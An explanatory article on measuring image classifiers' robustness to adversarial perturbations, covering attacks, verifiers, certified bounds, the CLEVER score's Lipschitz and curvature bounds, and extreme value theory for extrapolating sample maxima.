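# Extreme value theory for estimating how robust neural networks are to adversarial perturbations

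## What is a network's minimum adversarial perturbation, and why is it hard to measure?

A neural network's minimum adversarial perturbation at a given input is the size of the smallest change to that input that makes the network predict a different class. Researchers use it as a measure of robustness. Nobody can compute it exactly for most networks of practical size, so researchers work with upper or lower bounds instead. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values of samples, was first used to estimate such a bound in 2018. The method measures how steeply the network's output changes at random points near the input, then extrapolates from the steepest values in the sample to estimate the steepest value anywhere nearby.

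### Classifiers, margins and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes a list of d numbers, x, and returns K scores, f₁(x) to f_K(x), one per class. The predicted class, c, is the one with the highest score. An image has one number per pixel and colour channel, so d is 784 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 150,528 for ImageNet (larger colour photographs).

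Robustness depends on the lead of the predicted class over its rivals. For a rival class j, the margin is

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x).

If a network gives an image a score of 7.1 for "3" and 4.6 for "8", the margin against "8" is 2.5. A change to the image that makes this margin negative gives "8" a higher score than "3". A network with ten classes has nine such margins for each input, and its prediction stays the same as long as all nine are positive.

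The gradient of the margin lists the rates at which the margin changes with each of the d input entries. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes it at any single point with little computation. Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU units, which replace a number u with max(0, u). Such a network is piecewise linear, so the gradient stays constant as long as no unit switches between zero and positive, and can jump where one does.

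An adversarial example is an altered input that the network assigns to a class other than c. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). On ImageNet, the altered images were so close to the originals that people could not tell them apart (Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). A targeted attack looks for an input that the network assigns to one chosen class, while an untargeted attack accepts any class except c. The smallest untargeted change is therefore the smallest of the K − 1 minimum targeted changes.

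### The size of a change

"Smallest" has no meaning until someone fixes a way to measure size. Write δ for the list of changes to the input entries. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squares), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. Here are two ways of altering an image of three pixels:

| Change δ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
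|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.3 |

The second change is larger than the first in ℓ1 and ℓ2 but smaller in ℓ∞. Changing the norm can likewise reverse a ranking of networks by robustness, so a robustness figure is meaningless unless the norm is given.

With a norm chosen, the minimum adversarial perturbation at an input x₀ is

Δ = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the predicted class at x₀ + δ differs from c.

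The minimum adversarial perturbation size, Δ, is defined for one network and one input, so figures for a whole network are averages over many inputs. Szegedy and colleagues also required every altered pixel to stay within the valid range from 0 to 1, but later definitions often drop this condition. Dropping it allows more perturbations, which can reduce Δ but not increase it, so any perturbation size that is safe without the condition is also safe with it.

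The size of any adversarial perturbation is an upper bound β_U on Δ. A number β_L is a lower bound if no perturbation smaller than β_L can change the prediction. So β_L ≤ Δ ≤ β_U, and most work on measuring robustness involves either raising β_L or lowering β_U.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An attack is a search for adversarial examples. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Szegedy and colleagues found random sampling around an image inefficient because adversarial images are sparse in high-dimensional space. Attacks therefore usually use the gradient to move the input step by step in a direction that lowers the margin, while keeping the total change small.

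Any adversarial example the attack finds gives a valid upper bound on the minimum perturbation. It may not be the smallest, because gradient descent stops at a local minimum, which may not be the global one. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how far an attack overshoots the minimum on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for an exact solver. They paired each of ten images with its nine wrong labels and ran a strong iterative attack on all 90 cases. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the solver finished on 38 of them, and on those the attack's average distance was 0.042, close to the true average minimum of 0.038.

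The gap varied widely around that average, however. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the smallest perturbation the attack had found, and restarting the attack from random nearby points helped little. The 38 finished cases also seem to have been the easier ones, since the attack's average perturbation over all 90 was 0.063. How far the attack overshot on the other 52 is unknown.

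For a large network, nobody has the exact minimum perturbation to compare an attack's result with. If the network withstands a standard set of attacks, it may be robust or the attacks may be poor, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the usual evaluation cannot separate the two. They instead run a large pool of attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each input. This tightens the upper bound on the minimum perturbation, but the true minimum may still be smaller.

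### Lower bounds and what they cost

One adversarial example is enough to establish an upper bound, but a lower bound is a claim about all of the infinitely many inputs within some distance of x₀. An exact verifier can prove such a claim. It takes a network, an input and a radius, and returns either an adversarial example within that radius or a proof that none exists. Each example lowers β_U and each proof raises β_L, so repeatedly halving the interval between them closes in on Δ. Carlini and colleagues found their exact values this way, stopping when the interval was narrower than 0.001.

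The ReLU units make the smallest perturbation hard to compute. If we knew in advance which units were at zero and which were positive, the network would be a linear function and the smallest perturbation would be easy to find. But every unit that can switch between the two states within the radius doubles the number of possible patterns, so 300 such units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers rule out most patterns without listing them, but the problem is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the network's size.

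The minimum perturbation is also hard to approximate. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 lower bound within a factor of roughly ln n of the true minimum, where n is the number of neurons. Soltanalian (2026) showed in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, hard instances don't depend on finely tuned weights, because they remain after random noise is added to every weight and bias. These are all worst-case theorems, so they don't establish how hard the problem is for the networks people actually train.

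For those, the evidence is practical. Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could take a few hours on a single input of a network with 300 neurons and five input entries. Solvers have improved a great deal since then, and the 2026 international verification competition allowed 116 seconds per property on networks of this size. But Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. They report a trial of 60,000 robustness questions on six image classifiers trained to be certifiably robust. The verifier that won the competition left 2,994 questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of those on one network. Each question concerned a single fixed radius, and locating Δ takes several questions per image. Hadi Salman and colleagues also noted in *A Convex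 Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that one exact method was much slower on normally trained networks than on networks trained with verification in mind.

Proving a lower bound takes less computation than finding the exact minimum. Weng, Zhang and colleagues enclosed each ReLU unit whose input could be either positive or negative between two straight lines, and carried the resulting limits through the network layer by layer. The limits hold for every input within the radius, but they also include outputs that the network never produces. If the margin is positive throughout these limits, the radius is a certified bound, meaning a lower bound proven for this network and this input. The method is sound, because it never certifies a radius that contains an adversarial example, but incomplete, because a radius it fails to certify may still be safe.

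The price of incompleteness is slack. The following figures are ℓ∞ averages over 100 MNIST images with random target classes, from the experiments of Weng and colleagues:

| Network | Best certified bound | Exact minimum | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers of 20 neurons | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.034 | infeasible | 0.129 |
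| 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.024 | infeasible | 0.148 |

On the two small networks, the exact minimum is much closer to the attack's figure than to the certified bound, which is too low by a factor of between two and three. On the larger networks, the attack's figure is about four times the certified bound in one case and about six times in the other, and the exact minimum between them is unknown. Vincent Tjeng and colleagues computed exact minima with a faster solver in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). They also found a significant gap between the best certified bound and the exact minimum in every case, and the gap was wider for deeper networks.

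Even a very large network can be proved robust if it is designed for that purpose. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds image classifiers with one to two billion parameters from layers that can never amplify a change in their input, so computing an ℓ2 certificate takes very little computation. For an ordinary network, the same calculation multiplies the worst-case amplification of all the layers, and the resulting bound can be so loose that the certified radius is almost zero.

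Another approach, randomized smoothing, works with any classifier. It adds random noise to the input many times and takes a vote among the predictions. However, its guarantee applies only to this voting procedure, not the original network. It also needs around 2,000 runs of the network per input, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026).

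### A bound and an estimate of a bound

For an ordinary large network, attacks overestimate the minimum adversarial perturbation by an unknown amount, and certified bounds are too low or take too much computation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by the group behind the table above, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a statistical estimate instead. They objected that a robustness figure obtained from an attack depends on the attack as much as on the network, because a network trained to resist one attack can still be vulnerable to another. Their CLEVER score estimates a lower bound on the minimum perturbation from the network's scores at x₀ and its gradients at randomly chosen points nearby. It doesn't require a search for adversarial examples, and it took little enough computation for them to run it on full-size ImageNet classifiers.

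A lower bound on Δ is a proved statement. If the proof and the program that produced it are correct, no adversarial perturbation can be smaller than the bound. The condition about the program matters, because at the 2026 competition eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. An estimate of a lower bound is computed from a sample and can be larger or smaller than the quantity it estimates, so it may exceed Δ.

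Suppose that the minimum adversarial perturbation, Δ, is 0.040 and that the theory, given perfect knowledge of the gradients, would yield a lower bound of 0.030. An estimate of 0.025 or 0.035 differs from 0.030 but is still a valid lower bound on Δ, because no perturbation that small produces an adversarial example. An estimate of 0.050 is too high. It implies that the network is safe from perturbations between 0.040 and 0.050, where adversarial examples exist, and a user could not detect the error from the estimate alone.

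An attack that succeeds with a change of size 0.045 would expose such an error, because it would show that the estimate of 0.050 was not a lower bound. If every attack needs a change larger than 0.050, the estimate may be right, or the attacks may have missed a smaller change that works.

A method that relies on samples can still give a guarantee. Randomized smoothing does this by pairing its samples with a theorem and a stated confidence level, so the user knows how often the procedure may err. The CLEVER score is a single number with no confidence level, and Weng and colleagues describe it in their follow-up paper as an estimate "without certificates".

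## How does a limit on the gradient become a limit on the perturbation?

The CLEVER score estimates a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the network's prediction. The bound follows from a limit on how fast the margin can fall. If the margin at x₀ is 3 and never falls by more than 2 per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can bring it to zero. Running the network once at x₀ gives the margin. The limit on the rate of fall, called the local Lipschitz constant, is much harder to find because it depends on the gradient at every point near x₀.

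### Gradients and the dual norm

A small change δ to the input x₀ changes the margin by roughly ∇g(x₀)·δ, which is the sum of each gradient entry times the change in the matching input entry. How far a perturbation of a given size can lower this sum depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. In ℓ∞, a perturbation can change every input entry by its full size, so the effects of all the entries add up. In ℓ1, a perturbation lowers the sum most by putting the whole change into the entry whose gradient is largest in absolute value.

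The dual norm puts a number on this worst case. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define the dual norm of a vector v as the largest value of v·δ over all δ of size 1 or less. If the p-norm measures the perturbation, its dual is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The definition leads directly to Hölder's inequality:

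|v·δ| ≤ ‖v‖_q ‖δ‖_p.

Take a network with two input entries and the margin g(x) = 3 − x₁ − 2x₂. At x₀ = (0, 0) the margin is 3, and the gradient is (−1, −2) everywhere. Dividing the margin by the dual norm of the gradient gives a bound for each norm:

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of the gradient | Bound | Perturbation that reaches zero margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 1.5 | (0, 1.5) |
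| ℓ2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 1.34 | (0.6, 1.2) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 | 1 | (1, 1) |

Each perturbation in the last column is as large as the bound in its row, so all three bounds are exact. Hein and Andriushchenko noted in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) that the bounds are exact for every linear classifier. Using the wrong norm for the gradient can make the bound too large. Dividing by the ℓ2 norm when the perturbation is measured in ℓ∞ would give 1.34, but the perturbation (1, 1), whose ℓ∞ norm is only 1, already brings the margin to zero.

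### The theorem

Most networks are not linear, so their gradient varies from point to point, and the theorem uses its largest value. Write g_j for the margin against rival class j, and L_j for the largest dual norm that the gradient of g_j reaches anywhere. The theorem of Weng and colleagues states that the network still predicts class c at x₀ + δ whenever

‖δ‖_p < the minimum over rivals j of g_j(x₀) / L_j.

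The original proof starts from the definition of a Lipschitz constant. In a follow-up paper, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, give a version that shows where the gradient comes in. For a single rival, with the subscript dropped, it runs as follows:

1. By the mean value theorem, some point on the straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ has a gradient that accounts for the whole change in the margin. That is, g(x₀ + δ) = g(x₀) + ∇g(x₀ + sδ)·δ for some s between 0 and 1.
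2. By Hölder's inequality, the last term is at least −‖∇g(x₀ + sδ)‖_q ‖δ‖_p.
3. The gradient norm at that point is at most L, so g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖_p.
4. The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖_p < g(x₀)/L, so the rival cannot win.

If the perturbation is smaller than the smallest ratio over all rivals, every margin stays positive. When the input has a single entry, the proof is easy to picture. The graph of the margin g must stay between the two lines through (x₀, g(x₀)) with slopes L and −L, so it cannot reach zero before the falling line does.

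The class with the smallest ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant is not always the runner-up. If the runner-up has a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, switching the prediction to it takes a perturbation of size at least 2. Another class with a margin of 3 and a constant of 3 could need a perturbation of only 1.

L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, which is the difference between the two scores, and not of each score separately. Suppose that brightening an image raises the scores for "3" and "8" at the same steep rate. The margin does not change, but adding the Lipschitz constants of the two scores would count both increases and give a valid but smaller bound. Because L depends on how the two scores change relative to each other, Weng and colleagues call it the "cross-Lipschitz constant", a term they took from Hein and Andriushchenko.

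### Restricting the bound to a ball

The steepest gradient anywhere in the input space may lie far from x₀, in a region that no small perturbation can reach. The local version of the theorem therefore looks only at the ball of radius R around x₀, meaning all inputs within distance R. With L as the largest gradient norm in that ball, the bound for one rival becomes

min( g(x₀)/L, R ).

The cap at R is necessary because L limits the slope only inside the ball. If the margin is 10, L is 2 and R is 3, dividing the margin by L gives 5, but the margin could drop sharply just beyond distance 3, so the theorem guarantees only a distance of 3.

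Hein and Andriushchenko published this local bound in 2017, the year before the CLEVER paper. They argued that a good classifier should be nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between classes. Those sharp changes determine the global Lipschitz constant, but a local constant can be small at an input far from any of them. They also compared the bounds given by local and global constants on networks with one hidden layer, using the product of the layers' constants as the global value. The local bounds were larger on average in every case, by factors from about 1.4 on an MNIST network to almost 8 on a CIFAR-10 network.

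Hein and Andriushchenko proved their bounds by deriving a formula for an upper limit on L, but only for networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers. The same technique works for deeper networks in principle, but the computation grows rapidly because almost every path through the network needs separate treatment. Weng and colleagues kept the bound but estimated L from sampled gradients instead of using the formula.

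Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate L well for every ReLU network when perturbations are in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. The factor by which any such algorithm can be wrong grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Bounding the perturbation through L therefore replaces one hard problem, finding the nearest adversarial example, with another, finding the steepest gradient. The second problem is suitable for sampling because it involves the maximum of a quantity that can be computed at a single point.

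### Networks with ReLU units

The proof above assumes that the gradient exists everywhere and varies continuously. A ReLU network breaks this assumption at its kinks, the points where a neuron switches on or off, so the mean value theorem can fail. For example, if a margin stays flat over a distance of 1 and then falls at a rate of 2 over an equal distance, its average rate of fall is 1, but it doesn't fall at that rate at any point along the way.

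Weng and colleagues repair the proof with one-sided directional derivatives. The directional derivative of g at x in the direction d is the limit of (g(x + td) − g(x))/t as t shrinks to zero from above. It exists even at a kink, because it measures change only forward along d. They redefine L as the largest such derivative over all points in the ball and all directions d of size 1.

The straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ crosses a finite number of kinks, because a network has finitely many units and therefore finitely many patterns of active units. The kinks divide the line into pieces on which the margin is smooth, so the mean value theorem limits the margin's change on each piece to L times the length of the piece. Because the margin is continuous, its changes on the pieces add up to the total change. The lengths add up to ‖δ‖_p, so the total change is at most L‖δ‖_p, as before.

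Within a region where no unit switches, the largest directional derivative is the dual norm of the gradient. At a kink, each direction leads into one of the neighbouring regions, and the directional derivative is the slope in that region. The kinks therefore add no larger values, so the gradients inside the regions determine L.

However, backpropagation can return the wrong slope exactly at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x for every input and so has slope 1. PyTorch sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis proved that almost all choices of weights and biases rule out this error. Random sampling also avoids the error, because a point drawn uniformly from the ball has zero probability of landing on a kink.

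### Looseness and the choice of radius

For a curved margin, the bound can be far below the true minimum. Let the input be a single number, with g(x) = 1 − x² and x₀ = 0. The margin reaches zero at x = 1 and x = −1, so the minimum adversarial perturbation is 1. The slope at x is −2x, which means that the steepest slope within distance R is 2R. The local bound is then the smaller of 1/(2R) and R:

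| Radius R | Steepest slope L | Margin divided by L | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

A large ball includes steep slopes that a small perturbation never reaches, which lowers the ratio. A small ball avoids them, but the bound then cannot exceed its small radius R. Because the ratio never rises as R grows, the best radius is where the ratio equals R, and Hein and Andriushchenko find it by binary search. Even at that radius, the bound in the example is only 0.71, because it assumes that the margin falls at the steepest rate all the way from x₀, whereas the slope in the example starts at zero and only gradually becomes steep.

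Weng and colleagues set R to 5 in all their experiments rather than searching for the best radius, although their average scores ranged from about 0.05 to 3.3 in ℓ2 and from 0.001 to 0.26 in ℓ∞. If L were known exactly, a smaller ball would have given a bound at least as large, provided that its radius was no smaller than the original bound. In ℓ∞, a ball of radius 5 also includes many inputs that are not valid images, since the pixel range allows no change larger than 1. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that the maximum can be taken over only the valid inputs in the ball. This can lower L, and the bound then applies to perturbations that stay within the valid range.

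Using several radii removes much of the looseness. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) shows that if L(t) is the local Lipschitz constant in the ball of radius t, the margin can fall by at most the integral of L(t) from 0 to R. In the example, L(t) is 2t and the integral is R², which reaches the margin of 1 at R = 1. In practice, the paper divides the radius into 30 steps and uses the steepest slope for each step, which would give a radius of 0.98 here. This requires bounding L at 30 radii instead of one.

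Another refinement is possible because the proof only compares x₀ with one other point. It therefore needs a limit only on the slopes of straight lines from x₀ to other points in the ball, not on the slopes between every pair of points. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call this smaller limit the anchored Lipschitz constant. In the example with R = 1, the steepest line from x₀ has slope 1, half the steepest gradient, and the bound is again exact. But the gradient at a nearby point is not the slope of a line from x₀, so sampled gradients do not measure the anchored constant directly.

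### A bound that uses curvature

The first-order bound ignores the gradient at x₀ itself, which backpropagation gives exactly. In the extension paper, Weng and colleagues use this gradient together with a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. The method needs a margin that is twice differentiable, as in networks with tanh or sigmoid units. The second derivatives of the margin form a matrix H, the Hessian. Taylor's theorem then gives, for some s between 0 and 1,

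g(x₀ + δ) = g(x₀) + ∇g(x₀)·δ + ½ δᵀH(x₀ + sδ)δ.

Write γ for the margin at x₀, b for the dual norm of the gradient at x₀, and r for the size of δ. Let a be the largest norm of the Hessian in the ball, where the norm of H is the largest dual norm of Hv over all vectors v of size 1. For ℓ2 perturbations this is the spectral norm, the largest absolute eigenvalue of H. Applying Hölder's inequality to both terms gives

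g(x₀ + δ) ≥ γ − br − ½ar².

The right-hand side starts at γ and falls as r grows. Solving the quadratic equation for the point where it reaches zero gives the second-order bound

r = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a,

again capped at R. In the example g(x) = 1 − x², the margin γ is 1, the slope b at x₀ is 0 and the second derivative is −2 everywhere, so a = 2. The bound is √4/2 = 1, which is exact. Since a is the same for every radius, any R of at least 1 gives this result and the trade-off disappears. When a approaches zero, the formula approaches γ/b, the exact answer for a linear margin.

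The printed theorem mistakenly defines b with the p-norm of the gradient, while the proof requires the dual q-norm. The two norms are the same for ℓ2, so the error doesn't affect the paper's ℓ2 experiments, but it can make the bound too large for ℓ∞. In the linear example with gradient (−1, −2), the printed definition would give b = 2 and a bound of 3/2, although the true minimum is 1. Entesari and colleagues give the same formula with the dual norm.

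ReLU networks are excluded because their Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so estimating a from sampled Hessians would give a = 0. The formula would then treat the network as linear, ignoring the kinks where its gradient changes.

The second-order bound is not always the better one. From the result of Entesari and colleagues, it is at least as large as the first-order bound for a given rival when

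a ≤ 2L(L − b)/γ.

The second-order bound is larger than the first-order bound when the gradient at x₀ is much smaller than the steepest gradient in the ball and the curvature is moderate, but it is smaller when the slope changes quickly within a narrow range. For example, the margin g(x) = 0.996 + 0.004 cos(50x) − x is almost a straight line and reaches zero close to x = 1. With x₀ = 0 and R = 1, its slope has size 1 at x₀ and at most 1.2 in the ball, so the first-order bound is 0.83. But its second derivative reaches 10 in size, so the second-order bound is only 0.36.

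Curvature can also support a certified bound if the limit on the Hessian is proved rather than estimated from samples. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived limits on the Hessian's eigenvalues that hold for every input. For 44% of the MNIST cases on a two-layer network, their method found an adversarial point and proved that none was closer. The share fell to 23% with three layers and 20% with four. They note that the proved curvature limits can be very large for deep networks trained in the ordinary way, which makes the certificates small. To prevent this, they add a penalty on curvature during training.

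*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) goes one order further by computing the Hessian at x₀ and an upper limit on how fast the Hessian can change. The worst-case term then grows with r³ instead of r². This helps most for small perturbations, where r³ is much smaller than r².

### First-order and second-order scores on a CIFAR-10 network

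Weng and colleagues compared the two bounds on a seven-layer convolutional network with tanh units, which classified 72.6% of CIFAR-10 validation images correctly. They estimated both L and a from samples with extreme value theory, using 100 batches of 200 points for each. For every image they chose three target classes: the one the network considered least likely, a random one and the runner-up. The scores below are ℓ2 averages, next to the average perturbation that a strong attack needed:

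| Target class | First-order score | Second-order score | Attack | Images with a larger second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.310 | 46% |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.264 | 24% |
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.101 | 82% |

The second-order score did better than the first-order score only against the runner-up class, the target that the attack reached with the smallest perturbations. This fits the theory, because the worst-case curvature term grows with the square of the distance. Even for that target, the second-order average was only 0.026, compared with 0.024 for the first-order score. The second-order score was larger on 82% of the images, by 58% on average, but the first-order score was 77% larger on the other 18%.

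The two scores have similar averages, from which Weng and colleagues conclude that they agree, but on individual images the larger score typically exceeded the smaller by about half or more. The attack needed perturbations about four to seven times as large as the scores. Without knowing the true minimum perturbation, nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from loose bounds and how much from the attack.

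If L and a were known exactly, both bounds would be valid, and a user could compute both for each image and keep the larger. Entesari and Fazlyab combine their proved bounds in this way. Doing this with sampled values is risky, because an estimate of L or a that is too low produces a score that is too high, so the larger score may come from a worse estimate rather than a tighter bound.

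## What can a sample's largest values say about a maximum it never reached?

The steepest gradient in a sample cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant L, so using it in place of L gives a robustness bound that is too large, unless the sample includes the steepest point. The same problem arises whenever we estimate the largest possible value of a quantity from a sample. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate beyond the sample, and it applies to random quantities whatever their source. Let Y be such a quantity and let L be its right endpoint, the largest value it can take.

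If Y has any continuous distribution, each of N + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the largest, so a new draw exceeds the maximum of the previous N with probability 1/(N + 1). Junike and Oesting (2025) use this in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* to explain why the largest error on a test set is not the largest possible error. After 1,024 draws, the next has only about a 0.1% chance of exceeding the maximum so far, but we cannot infer from this how far that maximum lies below L.

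### How far the largest value falls short

To calculate the shortfall, we need to know how often Y comes close to its endpoint. Suppose that

P(Y > L − e) = (e/L)^c for e between 0 and L.

The exponent c is the shape parameter. With c = 1, Y is uniform between 0 and L, so 1% of draws land in the top 1% of the range. With c = 10, only one draw in 10²⁰ lands there.

The largest of n independent draws stays below L − e only if every draw does, which has probability (1 − (e/L)^c)ⁿ. Averaging over this distribution gives a mean shortfall of about

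L · Γ(1 + 1/c) · n^(−1/c).

For c ≥ 1 the gamma function Γ contributes a factor between 0.88 and 1, so the shortfall depends mainly on n^(−1/c):

| Shape c | Mean shortfall for n = 1,024 | Draws needed for a mean shortfall of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% of L | 100 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 7,900 |
| 5 | 23% | 6.5 billion |
| 10 | 48% | 6 × 10¹⁹ |

With c = 10, a robustness bound computed from the sample maximum would be almost twice the correct one. Halving the shortfall would take 1,024 times as many draws, so sampling more is impractical. The alternative is to extrapolate, which requires knowing the form of the distribution of sample maxima.

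### The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem

Let F(x) be the probability that Y is at most x. The maximum of n draws is at most x with probability F(x)ⁿ. As n grows, this probability tends to 0 for every x below L and equals 1 for every x at or above L. *Introduction to Extreme Value Theory* (de Haan, 2012) calls this limit degenerate because it takes only two values. To get a more informative limit, we shift the maximum and stretch it more as n grows, because its spread shrinks.

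The theorem concerns the rescaled maximum (M_n − b_n)/a_n, where M_n is the maximum of n independent draws from F, and a_n > 0 and b_n are constants. If its distribution approaches a non-degenerate limit G for some choice of these constants, then G belongs to one of three families, apart from a shift and a change of scale. *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* (Fraga Alves and Neves, 2013) gives them as follows, with α > 0. The examples in the last column come from University of Southern California course notes (USC, 2024).

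| Family | G(x) | Right endpoint of G | Distributions with this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−α)) for x > 0 | none | Cauchy |
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)) for all x | none | normal, gamma |
| Reverse Weibull | exp(−(−x)^α) for x < 0 | 0 | beta, including uniform |

The domain of attraction of G is the set of distributions F whose rescaled maxima converge to G. The theorem on maxima resembles the central limit theorem, but it only restricts what the limit can be if there is one, whereas the central limit theorem guarantees that rescaled averages converge to a normal distribution whenever the variance is finite. The Poisson and geometric distributions, for example, have finite variance but are in none of the three domains of attraction.

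The three families also fit into a single formula, the generalized extreme value distribution:

G(x) = exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)) where 1 + γx > 0.

A positive γ gives the Fréchet family, and a negative γ gives the reverse Weibull family, with γ = −1/c. At γ = 0 the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution. The formula is continuous in γ (Mhalla, 2025, *Extreme Value Theory*), and γ approaches zero as c grows, so a reverse Weibull distribution with a large c looks almost like a Gumbel distribution. A modest sample may not distinguish the two, even though only the reverse Weibull has a finite endpoint.

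### Location, scale and shape

For estimation, it is convenient to put the shift and scale back into the reverse Weibull formula. The probability that a maximum is at most y is then

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

The location a is the right endpoint, which we want to estimate. The scale b > 0 measures how far below the endpoint the maxima lie. About 63% of them fall within b of it, whatever the shape. The shape c > 0 determines how the maxima are distributed below the endpoint. With c = 1, they are densest right at the endpoint. With a large c, they cluster around a − b, and very few fall just below the endpoint.

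In the earlier example, setting e = L·z·n^(−1/c) turns the probability (1 − (e/L)^c)ⁿ into (1 − z^c/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−z^c) as n grows. For large n, the maximum of n draws therefore has approximately a reverse Weibull distribution with location L, scale L·n^(−1/c) and shape c. A larger sample reduces the scale but leaves the location and shape unchanged.

Extrapolation is possible because the mean shortfall and the standard deviation of the maxima are both proportional to b. The number of standard deviations between the mean maximum and the endpoint above it therefore depends only on the shape c. It is 1.0 for c = 1, 1.9 for c = 2, 4.4 for c = 5 and 8.3 for c = 10.

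Suppose the true endpoint L is 1, the shape c is 10, and we draw many batches of 1,024 values. The batch maxima have a mean of 0.524 and a standard deviation of 0.057, so the endpoint is 8.3 standard deviations above the mean. If we instead assumed that c was 5, the same mean and standard deviation would give an endpoint of 0.77, and if we assumed 20, they would give 1.45. The mean and standard deviation contain no information about which shape is right. The shape has to be estimated from finer features of the sample, such as how lopsided the maxima are, which take many more maxima to measure well.

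### Bounded quantities without a reverse Weibull limit

A bounded quantity need not have a reverse Weibull limit. The theorem describes the rescaled maximum, and the rescaling can push Y's finite endpoint out to infinity. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022), which estimates Lipschitz constants for designing controllers, wrongly argues that the limit must be reverse Weibull because the other two families have no upper limit. Weng and colleagues make the same mistake when they infer from a bounded gradient norm that its limit distribution must have a finite right endpoint.

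The negative Fréchet distribution, an example from Fraga Alves and Neves, shows how. In its simplest form, with endpoint L, P(Y > L − e) = exp(−1/e). On average, one draw in n lands above L − 1/ln n, so the maximum of n draws lies roughly there. Its distance to the endpoint is about 0.14 with 1,024 draws and still 0.07 with a million. The maxima vary by about 1/(ln n)², so the endpoint is about ln n times this spread away. That ratio is 6.9 for 1,024 draws and 13.8 for a million. It grows without limit as n increases, and the limit distribution of the rescaled maximum is Gumbel.

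The exact condition for a reverse Weibull limit is that Y has a finite endpoint L and that, for some c > 0 and every t > 0,

P(Y > L − te) / P(Y > L − e) → t^c as e → 0.

In other words, the probability of coming within e of the endpoint must shrink roughly like a power of e. The worked example satisfies this exactly. In the negative Fréchet example, the probability shrinks faster than any power of e.

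The Gumbel case also occurs in practice. Fraga Alves and Neves point to a study of athletics records that gave no estimate of the ultimate record in several events because the estimated γ was close to zero. They propose an endpoint estimator for this case that starts from the sample maximum and adds a weighted average of gaps between the sample's upper values, so the result always exceeds the largest observation. Several established estimators for the reverse Weibull case can return an endpoint below the largest observation.

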